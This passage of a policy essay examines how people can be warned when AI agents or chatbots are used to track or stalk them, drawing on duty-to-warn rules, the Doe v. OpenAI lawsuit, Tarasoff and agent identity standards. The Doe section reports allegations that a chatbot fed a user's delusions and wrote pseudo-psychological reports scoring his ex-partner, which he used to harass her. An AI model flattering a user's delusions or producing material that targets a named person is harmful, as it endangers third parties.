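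Women outside such programmes can have very different experiences. For *The risks of partner violence following HIV status disclosure* (2016), Colombini, James and colleagues interviewed 30 women with HIV at Kenyan clinics, and nearly a third reported physical or emotional violence. The researchers chose these women deliberately, so this is not an estimate for all patients. But the low rate in the 31 clinics is weak evidence about the women whom the questionnaire kept out.

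Withholding the patient's name also protects her less than it seems to. At least a quarter of the men whom Sharma and colleagues reached reported no more than one sexual partner in the previous three years, so they could easily guess who had named them. Staff sometimes faced hostility and even violence. The work cost about $32 per man tested, nearly half of it for staff.

This task would be harder for an AI provider than for a clinic. A clinic speaks first to the patient, who is most at risk from the notice, so it can ask her about violence and get her consent before anyone contacts her partner. In the car case, the provider's customer is the husband, and the provider cannot ask the wife whether he is violent without contacting her. An intermediary could ask her in private before mentioning the agent, and say nothing more if her answers suggested that it was not yet safe to tell her.

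### Warnings from intelligence agencies and the police

Intelligence agencies and police forces sometimes have to warn people about dangers that they discovered in secret. ODNI's *Duty to Warn* (ICD 191) is a 2015 directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. If an agency has credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping, it must warn the intended victim, American or not, or whoever is responsible for protecting them.

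An agency can waive this duty if the person already knows about the threat or if there is no reasonable way to warn them. It can also do so if a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information. Other grounds cover people who are at risk only because they have joined an armed conflict, and people whom the agency reasonably believes to be terrorists, drug traffickers or violent criminals. The directive offers these as examples and lets each agency decide which grounds to use. None of them covers the risk that the warning itself might provoke an attack on the victim.

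The officer who confirms that a threat is specific enough should not also decide whether to waive the duty to warn. If it is unclear whether a threat meets the threshold, and no ground for a waiver applies, the agency should warn the person at risk. The warning must leave out anything that would identify the agency's sources, and the agency must deliver it in person or by other verifiable means. The agency may warn anonymously if nothing else would protect its sources or staff, although an anonymous warning is harder to believe.

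Agencies must keep records of the warnings they give and of their reasons for withholding others. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*, an agency that warns an American inside the United States under the directive must also tell the director of the FBI, who keeps a record of it. Outsiders can seldom check these decisions. ICD 191 gives victims no right they can enforce in court. When the Knight First Amendment Institute asked for records about the duty to warn Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist murdered in 2018, the CIA, FBI, NSA and ODNI refused to confirm or deny that they had any, according to the institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*.

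British police warnings have a different legal basis. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that police who know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes must take reasonable measures to avoid it. The resulting notices used to be called "Osman warnings", according to Salford Safeguarding Children Partnership's *Threats to Life* (2025). In Northern Ireland, PSNI's *Threats to Life* (2017) calls the threshold "a high one". Once a threat meets it, officers should give the person as much information as possible to help them change their routines and improve their security.

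Police Scotland's *Threat to Life Warnings* (2023) addresses the risk that a warning will make matters worse. Officers must warn the intended victim of a real and immediate threat unless they have reasonable grounds not to. They must consider whether the warning could lead to violence against another person, aggravate existing violence or expose a source. If the senior officer decides against a warning, the force must record the reasons and find another way to reduce the threat. Preserving the victim's life takes precedence over protecting the source. The force owes the same duty to people involved in serious crime, although American agencies can waive it for them. It reviews each threat within about 48 hours, and then at least every seven days until the danger has passed.

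Scottish officers read the notice aloud where possible and must never leave a copy, so that an abusive partner cannot find one. In Northern Ireland, officers often hand over a booklet on self-protection.

Police Scotland can also serve a "disruption notice" on the suspected attacker to tell him they know about the threat. This is the opposite of keeping the principal uninformed, and it makes sense mainly for an organisation that can arrest him. An AI company that told a violent customer it had noticed his plans could not send officers to protect his wife if he then attacked her.

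These duties apply only to threats of death or serious harm. If a husband asks an agent every evening where the car has been, that alone would not meet the threshold. A provider can still use the rules as a model for deciding when to warn someone and who should decide.

### Whether to tell the wife in the car case

One side argues that a provider should withhold a notice that may provoke violence, because it cannot take the message back or protect the wife from her husband's reaction. Victims may also have good reasons for keeping quiet. An attorney told Freed and colleagues about a client who preferred to put up with harassment because she thought reporting it would put her in more danger. On this view, a company that knows almost nothing about the marriage should not force a crisis on the wife.

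Supporters of notice reply that silence also endangers the wife, because her husband continues to learn where she drives, including any trip to a lawyer or a shelter. A case manager told Freed and colleagues about an abuser who tracked a woman's phone to the case manager's building and kicked in the front door. The attorney's client could choose to stay silent because she knew about the harassment, but the wife in the car case cannot weigh a risk she does not know about. Withholding notice when there are signs of violence would also let a husband keep his surveillance secret by being more threatening.

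More accurate screening would not solve the problem. Suppose that 1,000 husbands use agents in this way and 100 of them are violent. The provider screens their instructions for warning signs and withholds the notice when it finds any. With invented but fairly generous accuracy figures, the result might be as follows.

| | Violent husband | Non-violent husband |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs found, notice withheld | 70 | 90 |
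| No warning signs found, notice sent | 30 | 810 |

Some people will object to the 30 notices sent to women with violent husbands because they could provoke violence, while others will object that 70 women in danger were told nothing. If the provider got better at recognising violent husbands, fewer women would receive a dangerous notice, but more of those at greatest risk would be left uninformed. A provider that saw only the words "my wife" and a car's location would be much worse than this at telling violent husbands from others.

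Suspected violence is therefore a better reason for the provider to change how it tells the wife than never to tell her. Any way of contacting her directly is risky because the couple share a home, a car and perhaps a phone plan. An intermediary would be safer, but the provider doesn't know which doctor or advocate she sees, and finding out would mean investigating her further. The provider would probably have to ask a domestic violence organisation or the police for help, and they might have no safe way to reach her either.

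The provider may therefore have to withhold the notice from some wives, at least for a time. The rules for police and intelligence agencies suggest how to keep this from becoming an easy excuse. Someone other than the person who assessed the danger should approve the decision, record the reasons and set a date for reviewing it. Police Scotland's requirement to find another way of reducing the threat matters most here, because withholding the notice would not protect a wife from the danger created by the agent's reports if it kept reporting her trips every evening.

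## What providers do when they learn that an outsider is at risk

Police forces and intelligence agencies have written rules for warning people in danger, but AI companies that discover a threat have much less to guide them. *Doe v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026, is about what such a company owes the person at risk. The plaintiff, using the name Jane Doe, claims that OpenAI had evidence that a ChatGPT user was stalking her but neither stopped him nor warned her. The case concerns a chatbot, but the provider of an agent that tracks someone on a schedule could also have evidence in a customer's account that he is harming someone else.

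### The account that OpenAI restored

Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed for Doe on 9 April, describes her ex-boyfriend as a 53-year-old entrepreneur who came to believe, after months of heavy ChatGPT use, that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. Doe alleges that OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged his delusions and wrote dozens of reports about her in the style of a psychological assessment. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. She says he sent these reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

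Doe has no direct access to his chats. Her account of his dealings with OpenAI comes largely from emails on which he blind-copied her.

| Date | What Doe alleges | Her evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI deactivates his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejects his appeal the same day | OpenAI's emails to him |
| 29 August | OpenAI restores the account and apologises | OpenAI's email to him |
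| By 31 August | He sends OpenAI's Trust and Safety team a link to a report that scores Doe by name | His email |
| About 25 September | His list of chats includes "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" | A screenshot he sent her |
| 13 November | Doe reports him to OpenAI | Her email |
| 14 November | OpenAI's support address replies | OpenAI's email to her |
| December and January 2026 | He threatens her | Voicemails and texts |

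Her lawyers allege that in August a human reviewer restored an account that contained the two chats in the screenshot and named people he was targeting. The evidence that the account contained those chats at the time is weak. The screenshot dates from nearly four weeks after the review, and the lawyers themselves cite the chats' titles as a sign that he got worse after OpenAI restored his access. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, the law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that the "fetal suffocation" title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women harms the fetus. One of the papers the man listed for OpenAI was about that theory, which supports Volokh's reading.

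The weapons flag may have been a mistake too. OpenAI told him it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, and his papers covered aerosols and the airways, which an automated filter might confuse with chemical weapons. But a reviewer could correctly decide he was not making a weapon and still overlook the woman he was harassing. The report he sent two days later was a more direct sign of the risk to Doe because it gave her full name. She alleges that the Trust and Safety team replied with advice about logging in.

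In her own report, Doe gave OpenAI the user's name and email address, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker" and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to review it carefully. She says she heard nothing more. Two of the hardest problems in notifying an outsider are identifying the person and finding a way to reach them, but OpenAI now knew who Doe was and had a working address for her. It could have told her what it found by answering her email.

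Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On 8 April the court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to the facility.

### What Doe asked for and what she got

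Edelson PC asked the court for five emergency measures in *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). Judge Harold Kahn ruled on 13 April, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes the order.

| Doe's request | Position after the hearing |
|---|---|
| Bar the man from all OpenAI products | His account stays locked until a hearing on 6 May |
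| Make sure he has not opened new accounts | OpenAI had already agreed to take some steps |
| Tell Doe if he tries to use ChatGPT | No such order reported |
| Tell other potential victims and the police, if OpenAI has reason to think he is a threat | No such order reported |
| Preserve his chat logs and give them to Doe | OpenAI must give copies to her lawyers by 17 April |

The reported order leaves out only the two requests for notice, although a notice would reveal far less about the man than the logs do. It would have disclosed only that he had tried to sign in, while the logs could contain everything he had told a chatbot for months about his health, his beliefs and other people.

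Doe wanted information mainly so that she could protect herself. Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* reports that, according to one of her lawyers, the man had threatened her since his release and OpenAI could help reveal his location and plans. For the longer term, the lawsuit seeks damages and better internal procedures, including prompt review of credible stalking reports and a documented reason whenever staff reverse a safety flag. Her lawyers write that they want to compel OpenAI to warn the people its records identify as targets, but their detailed list of permanent remedies does not include such warnings.

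OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Doe's lawyers counter that she had told the company five months earlier. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), the company said it was reviewing her filing and had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The statement did not address whether OpenAI should have warned her.

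At the hearing, OpenAI argued that cutting a person off from ChatGPT for every purpose might violate his right to free speech. It relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social networks. Volokh shares the concern, especially because the man was not a party to the case and the court did not hear from him. OpenAI can still close an account voluntarily, since the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. The objection is much weaker against a notice, which would not affect the man's access.

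### The duty to warn

American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

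The court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, the therapist might have to warn the victim, tell the police or take some other step. The court based this duty on the *special relationship* between therapist and patient, which it considered close enough to make the therapist responsible for people the patient endangered.

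Courts and legislators soon set limits. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The same court found no duty to warn because nobody could have identified the victim in advance. Under a later California law, therapists are liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Some other states permit therapists to warn but do not require it, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt the duty in 1999.

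Even if the rule applied to AI companies, it would not cover most tasks in which an agent monitors someone. A husband who asks an agent where his wife has driven has not threatened her, and a provider that sees only a tracking tag's coordinates cannot identify the person carrying it.

The argument for extending *Tarasoff* to AI companies is strongest when a user names his target. The company may then have a written record of the threat, while a therapist has to reconstruct what was said from memory and notes. The company can also close the account immediately, and it may be the only party besides the user who knows about the threat. In Doe's case, it also had a complaint from the target herself.

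An AI company's relationship with its users is much less like a therapist's with patients than a long conversation may suggest. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients, is trained to assess violence, and can ask a follow-up question or arrange to see the patient again the next day. A chatbot's provider has no clinician in the conversation, and its users include novelists, people playing games, and people venting anger they will never act on.

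A duty to warn could also discourage troubled people from confiding in anyone. A dissenting judge made this argument in *Tarasoff*, and in 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards found some support for it. Edwards estimated that state laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5%, though other differences between the states could account for some of the increase. If the effect is real, a provider known to report its users might drive dangerous people to a service that nobody monitors.

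Basing a duty on what the company knows would also let it reduce its liability by monitoring chats less. The *Tarasoff* standard partly avoids this problem by including what a therapist should have known. But courts can measure therapists against professional standards, and there is no equivalent consensus on how closely a company should read its users' chats.

Doe's lawyers, Edelson PC, also rely on the general duty not to expose someone to an unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. This duty does not require a special relationship. On this theory, OpenAI did more than fail to rescue a stranger, because its product wrote the reports that the man used against Doe and its staff restored his account. If a court accepted this, the same reasoning might cover a provider whose agent itself follows someone around town. It would be harder to apply to a provider whose model only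 discussed a plan that the user carried out alone.

In a different case, a woman sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing his plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

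The first half of that defence would be less convincing against Doe, at least from 13 November 2025, when she told OpenAI who was stalking her and how. The second half could still succeed, because knowing about a danger does not by itself create a legal duty to warn. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that OpenAI and other companies have also argued in such cases that chatbot output is free speech, that product liability law does not cover it, and that they are not directly responsible for users' crimes.

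At least one case has gone forward despite those arguments. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths. But the judge was deciding whether the case should wait for similar ones in state court, so the ruling is weak evidence about whether AI companies have a duty to warn.

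### False alarms and private conversations

Threats against specific people are rare, so a provider that searched for them would mostly find false alarms, as phones do when they search for hidden trackers. In an invented example, a provider with a billion users might have 1,000 who are each planning to hurt a particular person in a given month, or one user in a million. Human review helps, but it may not help enough.

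| Stage | Genuine threats | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags 90% of the genuine cases and 1 in 10,000 other users | 900 | about 100,000 |
| Reviewers pass on 90% of the genuine cases and 1% of the false alarms | 810 | about 1,000 |

More than half the cases that reached the police or a supposed victim would still be false. At ten minutes each, the reviews would require about 105 people working full-time, and ten minutes is not long to read months of conversation. A provider could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but it would miss more of the 1,000.

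A mistaken referral to the police could send armed officers to an innocent person's home. A provider that notifies a woman by mistake could persuade her that a harmless former partner wants to kill her, and she would have no way to check.

A reviewer can read a chat accurately and still be unsure of the facts. In a suit filed later in 2026, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. He learned of the alleged plan from a handwritten list of substances and doses, not from OpenAI. He says his wife had asked the chatbot about oleander, a poisonous plant, while claiming to fear that he might feed it to her. A reviewer who read that conversation would have had to decide which spouse was in danger. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case for insufficient evidence. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI banned her and gave information to investigators.

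Users also object to having their chats read. Two have brought a proposed class action over the review of millions of conversations by "strangers" at outside companies, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were. OpenAI itself defended users' privacy in court in December 2025, when it opposed an order to give opposing parties 20 million conversations, arguing that they contained sensitive information about users who had no chance to object (OpenAI, 2025). Disclosing one stalker's chats to his victim would be a much smaller intrusion because it would affect far fewer people, but he would have no chance to object either.

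### Whom providers say they will contact

OpenAI explained in August 2025 that its systems flag conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others and send them to a small team of reviewers. The reviewers can ban the user, and may refer the case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At that time OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

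One case suggests how providers are supposed to respond. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to kidnap, rape and kill his ex-girlfriend in Florida. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the company told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Palm Beach. A court gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her. *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, published in Ukrainian by bzh.life, bases this account on a report in the German newspaper *Bild*, so the details may be imprecise. If the account is right, OpenAI left the police to decide how to protect the woman.

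After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI promised the Canadian government in a letter that it would strengthen its police referral system and set up direct contacts with law enforcement. Edelson PC cites this letter as a public commitment to notify "law enforcement or potential victims". But the promises it quotes concern law enforcement and the detection of dangerous users, and none includes contacting a victim.

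Google's general policy on government requests similarly allows the company to give information to a public agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly inform the authorities. The article does not require the service to tell the person threatened, and it is unclear how far the act covers private conversations with a chatbot.

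American privacy law helps explain the preference for the police. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that carry or store messages may voluntarily disclose their contents. In an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, the act allows disclosure to a government body but has no matching exception for the intended victim. However, companies may give private parties some account records that do not reveal what anyone wrote. Doe's request to hear about attempted logins would therefore probably have been easier to grant than her request for the chats. The act may not apply to chatbots in the usual way, since the company's own system receives the user's messages and recipients may generally agree to disclosure.

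The documents that describe how models should behave do not call for the model to warn outsiders. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not harm or deceive other people on a principal's behalf, but for now it should also essentially rule out reporting human misconduct to outside parties without authorisation. Claude could refuse to help a user track an ex-partner, but it should not find her number and text her a warning. OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, told the model in its February 2025 version to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm", including harm to third parties, but only within the conversation. These limits are sensible because a user could easily trick a model into sending a false accusation, but they mean that any warning has to come from the provider's staff or from a separate system that the provider controls.

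OpenAI's trusted-contact feature lets a user nominate someone for the company to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The nomination can supply the contact details that a provider normally lacks for people outside its platform, so in principle the contact does not need an account. But the feature is meant to protect the user, who also chooses the contact. A man who is stalking his ex-partner will not nominate her to be warned about him, and if he did, it would probably be to frighten or manipulate her.

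### When the outsider contacts the provider

Providers rarely contact outsiders, so an outsider who learns about the surveillance some other way may have to contact the provider herself. Doe had to email two general addresses, and customer support answered. She could identify the right company and account only because her stalker had copied her on his emails. The ex-partner in the tag case would not know the company or the account.

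People in the EU can use the GDPR to ask a company what data it holds about them, but this can backfire. If the provider is only a processor, it will normally refer the request to the controller, who in the profile case could be the person who ordered the reports. A provider should therefore check whether a request suggests stalking before forwarding it.

The provider must also consider that the person reporting abuse may be the abuser. OpenAI had heard from both sides in Doe's case, and the man wrote first. He sent the Trust and Safety team his report on Doe, which he described as the product of "the greatest relational abuse" he had ever suffered. Anyone who believed whoever complained first, or whoever used the language of abuse more fluently, could have sided with him.

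The logs are better evidence than proof of identity, which would not have settled the matter because both people were who they claimed to be. Doe had described particular documents and given the email address of the account that produced them, so a reviewer could have looked for those documents and seen who had asked for them. A protective order, a police reference or a letter from a victim advocate would also help, but a provider that insisted on one would exclude people too frightened to go to the police.

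How much proof the provider needs should depend on what it is about to do. The table shows one way to match them.

| Response to a report | Harm if the reporter is really the abuser | Enough to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | Very little | Any specific report |
| Have a person read the relevant chats | A reviewer sees an innocent user's private messages | Details that match a real account |
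| Suspend the account | The victim may lose information she needs | Evidence of abuse in the logs |
| Tell the reporter when the user signs in | The abuser learns when the victim is online | Confirmation from the police or a court |
| Hand over the chats | The abuser may learn where she is or how she plans to leave | A court order |

Under these rules, Doe's email would have been enough for OpenAI to preserve the logs and read the relevant chats in November, without telling her anything confidential.

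The provider's first reply to a report should be the same whether or not the reported account exists. Otherwise, a husband could find out whether his wife has an account by reporting her as a stalker. The reply can still give the reporter a reference number, a date for the next update and the name of an organisation that can help her in the meantime. The Digital Services Act already requires more of hosting services, which must tell people who report illegal content what they decided. An AI provider could tell a reporter that it had found a violation and acted on it, provided that its reviewer had first established from the logs that she was the person at risk.

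### Why organisations are easier to tell

Companies are better placed than private people to receive a warning. Many publish an address for security reports, and since 2022 the IETF has had a standard format for this called security.txt. A company puts a text file at a fixed location on its website, with at least one contact and an expiry date so senders know whether the details are current. The security team can then check the warning against the company's own records.

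Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026 and learned that the agent was OpenAI's only when the two companies' investigations connected. OpenAI had been running the agent itself, so it had no customer's privacy to protect, and it could tell Hugging Face without provoking violence at home. The delay came from working out that both companies were investigating the same event. In her own case, Doe had already made the equivalent connection for OpenAI when she wrote to it in November.

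## Applying the tracker approach to AI agents

Doe knew which company to write to only because her stalker had copied her on his emails. A phone can detect a hidden tag without the stalker revealing it, and a similar warning about AI agents would reach people whose stalkers tell them nothing. But tracker alerts depend on conditions that AI agents mostly don't meet.

### What makes tracker alerts possible

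The tracker approach requires a physical object near the person, so that her phone can pick up its radio signal. Tag makers have to use a signal that any phone can recognise, and the phone's maker has to be willing to warn its own customer about somebody else's tag. The finding network also needs a way to refuse to locate tags that break the rules, because otherwise a stalker could buy one that breaks them. The IETF charter for DULT calls for such a mechanism, including a way to handle older tags that cannot update, but the draft that described one has lapsed.

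| | Tag case | Car case | Lock case | Profile case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object near the affected person | The tag | The car | The lock | None |
| Shared signal that her phone recognises | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company that could warn her | Her phone's maker | The car maker | The lock maker | The social network |
| Company that could cut off the agent's access | The finding network | The car maker | The lock maker | The social network, in part |

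Even in the tag case, her phone has only the tag to detect, because the agent runs on the provider's servers.

The car and the lock are physical objects, but a radio signal from them would not help much. A stranger's tag is suspicious because it has no good reason to travel with the person carrying it. The wife in the car case already knows she is in a car, and a signal that the car can report its position would be the same on every trip, whoever was looking. She needs to know that somebody checks the car's location every evening, and that information is on the car maker's servers.

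Delano and colleagues write that their threat model probably does not apply to monitoring apps that work without a tag, easily discoverable home devices, connected cars, or accounts for cloud services and social media. They considered it infeasible to analyse in one document every technology that can reveal someone's location. Under the charter, however, the group should not prevent makers of larger products, such as headphones and bicycles, from adopting the protocol.

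Most agents work in the places on DULT's list of exclusions, and only one of the four cases, the tag, falls within its scope. The exclusions are reasonable for a group working on Bluetooth signals, but they mean a warning about agents would need a different protocol, not an extra code in the existing one.

### Warning people through the service the agent uses

An agent can find the car only through the car maker's servers, just as the landlord's agent can change the tenant's hours only through the lock maker's servers. These companies can see the request and may already know the person it affects. The nearest substitute for a tracker alert is therefore a warning from the service the agent uses.

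Such a service could both warn the affected person, as her phone does with tags, and cut off the agent's access, as a finding network might do to a tag. It also has better evidence than a phone, which infers from repeated sightings that a tag is following its user and is often wrong. A car maker, for example, can record exactly when an account requested the car's location, though most of those requests will be innocent.

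Conflict of interest is more of a problem. A phone maker that warns about a hidden tag is protecting its own customer from someone else. A car maker would be warning one driver about another, and the second driver may be the customer who bought the car and pays for the app.

The lock case suits this approach best if the tenant has her own account with the lock maker. The company could tell her that her hours had changed, that software had made the change through the landlord's account, and which reference number to quote in a complaint. She would still need someone with the power to review the change. In the profile case, the social network can reach the woman easily but may not be able to see who is watching her. Anyone may be able to read her public posts without signing in, and an agent might read a search engine's copy without contacting the network.

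### The car case, step by step

Suppose the wife has her own login to the car maker's app, on a phone her husband does not check. The following protocol is hypothetical.

1. The car maker registers her as a driver, confirms her contact details with her directly and lets her choose where to receive alerts.
2. The husband connects his agent to the car's account. He does not give the agent his password. Instead, he approves a credential that lets it read the car's location and do nothing else.
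3. At 19:00 each day, the agent asks for the location. Its request includes the credential, an identifier for that particular agent and the provider's digital signature.
4. The car maker checks all three, returns the location and records the request.
5. Once the agent has read the location on three days in a week, the car maker adds an entry to a log that both drivers can see, and alerts the wife through the channel she chose.
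6. She can read the entry, get advice from the organisation it names, and quote its reference number to the car maker or the agent's provider.

She might see an entry like this.

| Field | Entry | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The car's location | The car maker's records |
| Time | 19:00 every day since 1 December | The car maker's records |
| Software | Agent 789, run by Example AI | The identifier and signature |
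| Authorised by | The car's registered owner | The credential |
| Stated purpose | "Family car reminders" | The husband or his agent |
| Reference | A ten-character code | The car maker |

The car maker can vouch for the data and the time but not the purpose, which the husband could word however he liked, so it should mark that field as unverified or leave it out. The log should also omit the locations themselves, or it would give him a second record of her trips. It should not show him whether she has opened an entry.

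If the wife then stopped sharing the location, the agent would report that it could not find the car, which might alert her husband. The app should explain this before offering her that option.

### Where the protocol breaks down

The first step fails if the wife has no login of her own. The car maker may not know that she exists or how to contact her. It could require the owner to name everyone who drives the car, but a controlling husband could leave her out or enter an address that he checks. If he administers the account, he may also be able to remove her later. The company would have to treat access to the log as belonging to her and continue it even if he removed her from the account.

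The third step fails if the agent signs in as the husband. It might open the car maker's website in his browser, where he is already logged in, or use his saved password in the app. The company would then see an ordinary visit from its customer. This is a common way to run agents, even in businesses. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared access keys, and the rest let them use people's credentials. Households have fewer rules about this than companies, so the share of home agents with their own identities may well be lower.

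An agent can also get the location indirectly. If the car's app emails the husband a summary of each day's trips, the agent can read the email without sending the car maker a request. Or the agent may ask a smart-home hub that already has access to the car, in which case the log would show the hub but not the agent. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0, the usual system for giving one service limited access to another, handles a single handover of authority well but has no standard way to trace authority through several handovers.

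The car maker could avoid some of these problems with a simpler design that logs every reading of the car's location, whether by a person or a program, including automatic emails and connected hubs. The wife would then learn that her husband's account had checked on her at 19:00 every evening. Knowing that an agent made the checks would help her complain to the right company, but she does not need to know this to understand that he is watching her. This design needs no new standard for agents, and it also covers a husband who checks the app himself.

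### What identifiers and credentials would add

Researchers and standards groups have proposed several ways to identify agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The identifier could come with the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and links to any other agents the instance had created. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) earlier called such information an "agent card". With an instance identifier, the car maker could tell the husband's nightly task apart from everything else the same provider's agents were doing.

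Chan and colleagues describe a scheme in which an agent's ID goes to those who interact with it, such as other agents and the services it uses. Auditors and regulators might obtain the ID later, but someone the agent watches without contacting would not receive it. In one of their scenarios, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming online forums. The forums report its ID to the provider, which investigates and may shut the agent down and notify its user. The scenario includes no step for telling the people who received the spam.

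IDs help outsiders more in another scenario. An agent creates several sub-agents, possibly at different providers, and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police can use the linked IDs to trace the calls to one user. The victims don't have to read an ID themselves, because the telephone company has kept it and is easy to contact. The wife could use the car maker in the same way, but the scam victims at least know that somebody phoned them.

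A service also needs to know whether a user has authorised the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) builds on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people sign in to one service with an account from another. The paper's design uses three digital tokens: one identifies the user, one describes the agent, and one authorises the agent. The user signs the third token, which refers to the other two. The service can check the three tokens against each other before it gives the agent access.

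A related proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), includes an example token for an email assistant. The token lists the agent's model and provider, the user who delegated the task, the purpose, and permissions such as reading and drafting email, and it expires after 24 hours. A similar token with the permission "read the car's location" would supply most of what the car maker needs for its log. But a valid token would prove only that the husband had authorised the agent. He is entitled to see where his own car is, and the token would not show whether his wife knew.

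### Signatures, description files and contact addresses

The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* working group covers how automated software can prove its identity to websites. This software includes search eng*crawlers* and AI agents that visit sites for their users. The group's main draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), describes a method for proving this identity.

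1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The agent signs its request to a website with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the key. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A missing signature does not show whether a request is human or automated, because most requests of both kinds are unsigned. The car maker therefore could not assume that an unsigned visit came from the husband in person.

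The charter covers an agent that loads a car maker's ordinary web page, but it excludes interfaces meant only for software, which agents would normally use to ask the car maker for a location. It also excludes authenticating the agent's user and defining a vocabulary for bots' intended actions, both of which would make a notice more useful.

In the profile case, the social network could learn from signatures that a certain provider's agents had opened a woman's page 30 times in a month, but not whether one man had checked it every day or 30 recruiters had each looked once. Giving each user a separate key would solve this, but Meunier and Major warn that such a key could be used to track the user across the web.

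Signatures are also imperfect evidence of which agent visited a page. The draft lets an agent sign only the website's name, and anyone who captures that signature can reuse it for other pages on the site until it expires. A log could then show a visit by an agent that never opened the page. Signing the page's full address makes this much harder.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public file that describes an agent. The file can include a name, contact addresses, the purpose of collecting data and how often the agent is likely to visit. The agent's operator writes the entries, and nearly all of them are optional. One field distinguishes requests that a user has initiated from autonomous scanning, but a report that a user ordered once and an agent repeats every night does not fit neatly into either category.

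This file is for people who run websites. It describes the agent in general, so a general-purpose assistant would have the same entry whether it was planning a holiday or following somebody's posts. An outsider could use the contact address, but only if she knew which agent's file to open. Google's A2A protocol, which agents use to find and work with each other, has a similar limit. Otsuka and colleagues explain that it lets an agent check that another agent's description has not been altered, but leaves decisions about identity and authority to other systems.

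RFC 9116 already specifies security.txt, a format for publishing a company's security contact. An outsider who knows the provider's name can use it to find out where to write. But the people who read those messages expect reports of software flaws and may have no procedure for someone who thinks a customer is following her.

| Building block | What the service learns | What the affected person learns | Status in December 2026 |
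|---|---|---|---|
| Instance identifier | Which agent is acting, and perhaps its history | Nothing, unless she deals with the agent or the service tells her | Proposal |
| Delegation token | Who authorised the agent, and to do what | Nothing directly | Proposals for agents; ordinary OAuth tokens are in wide use |
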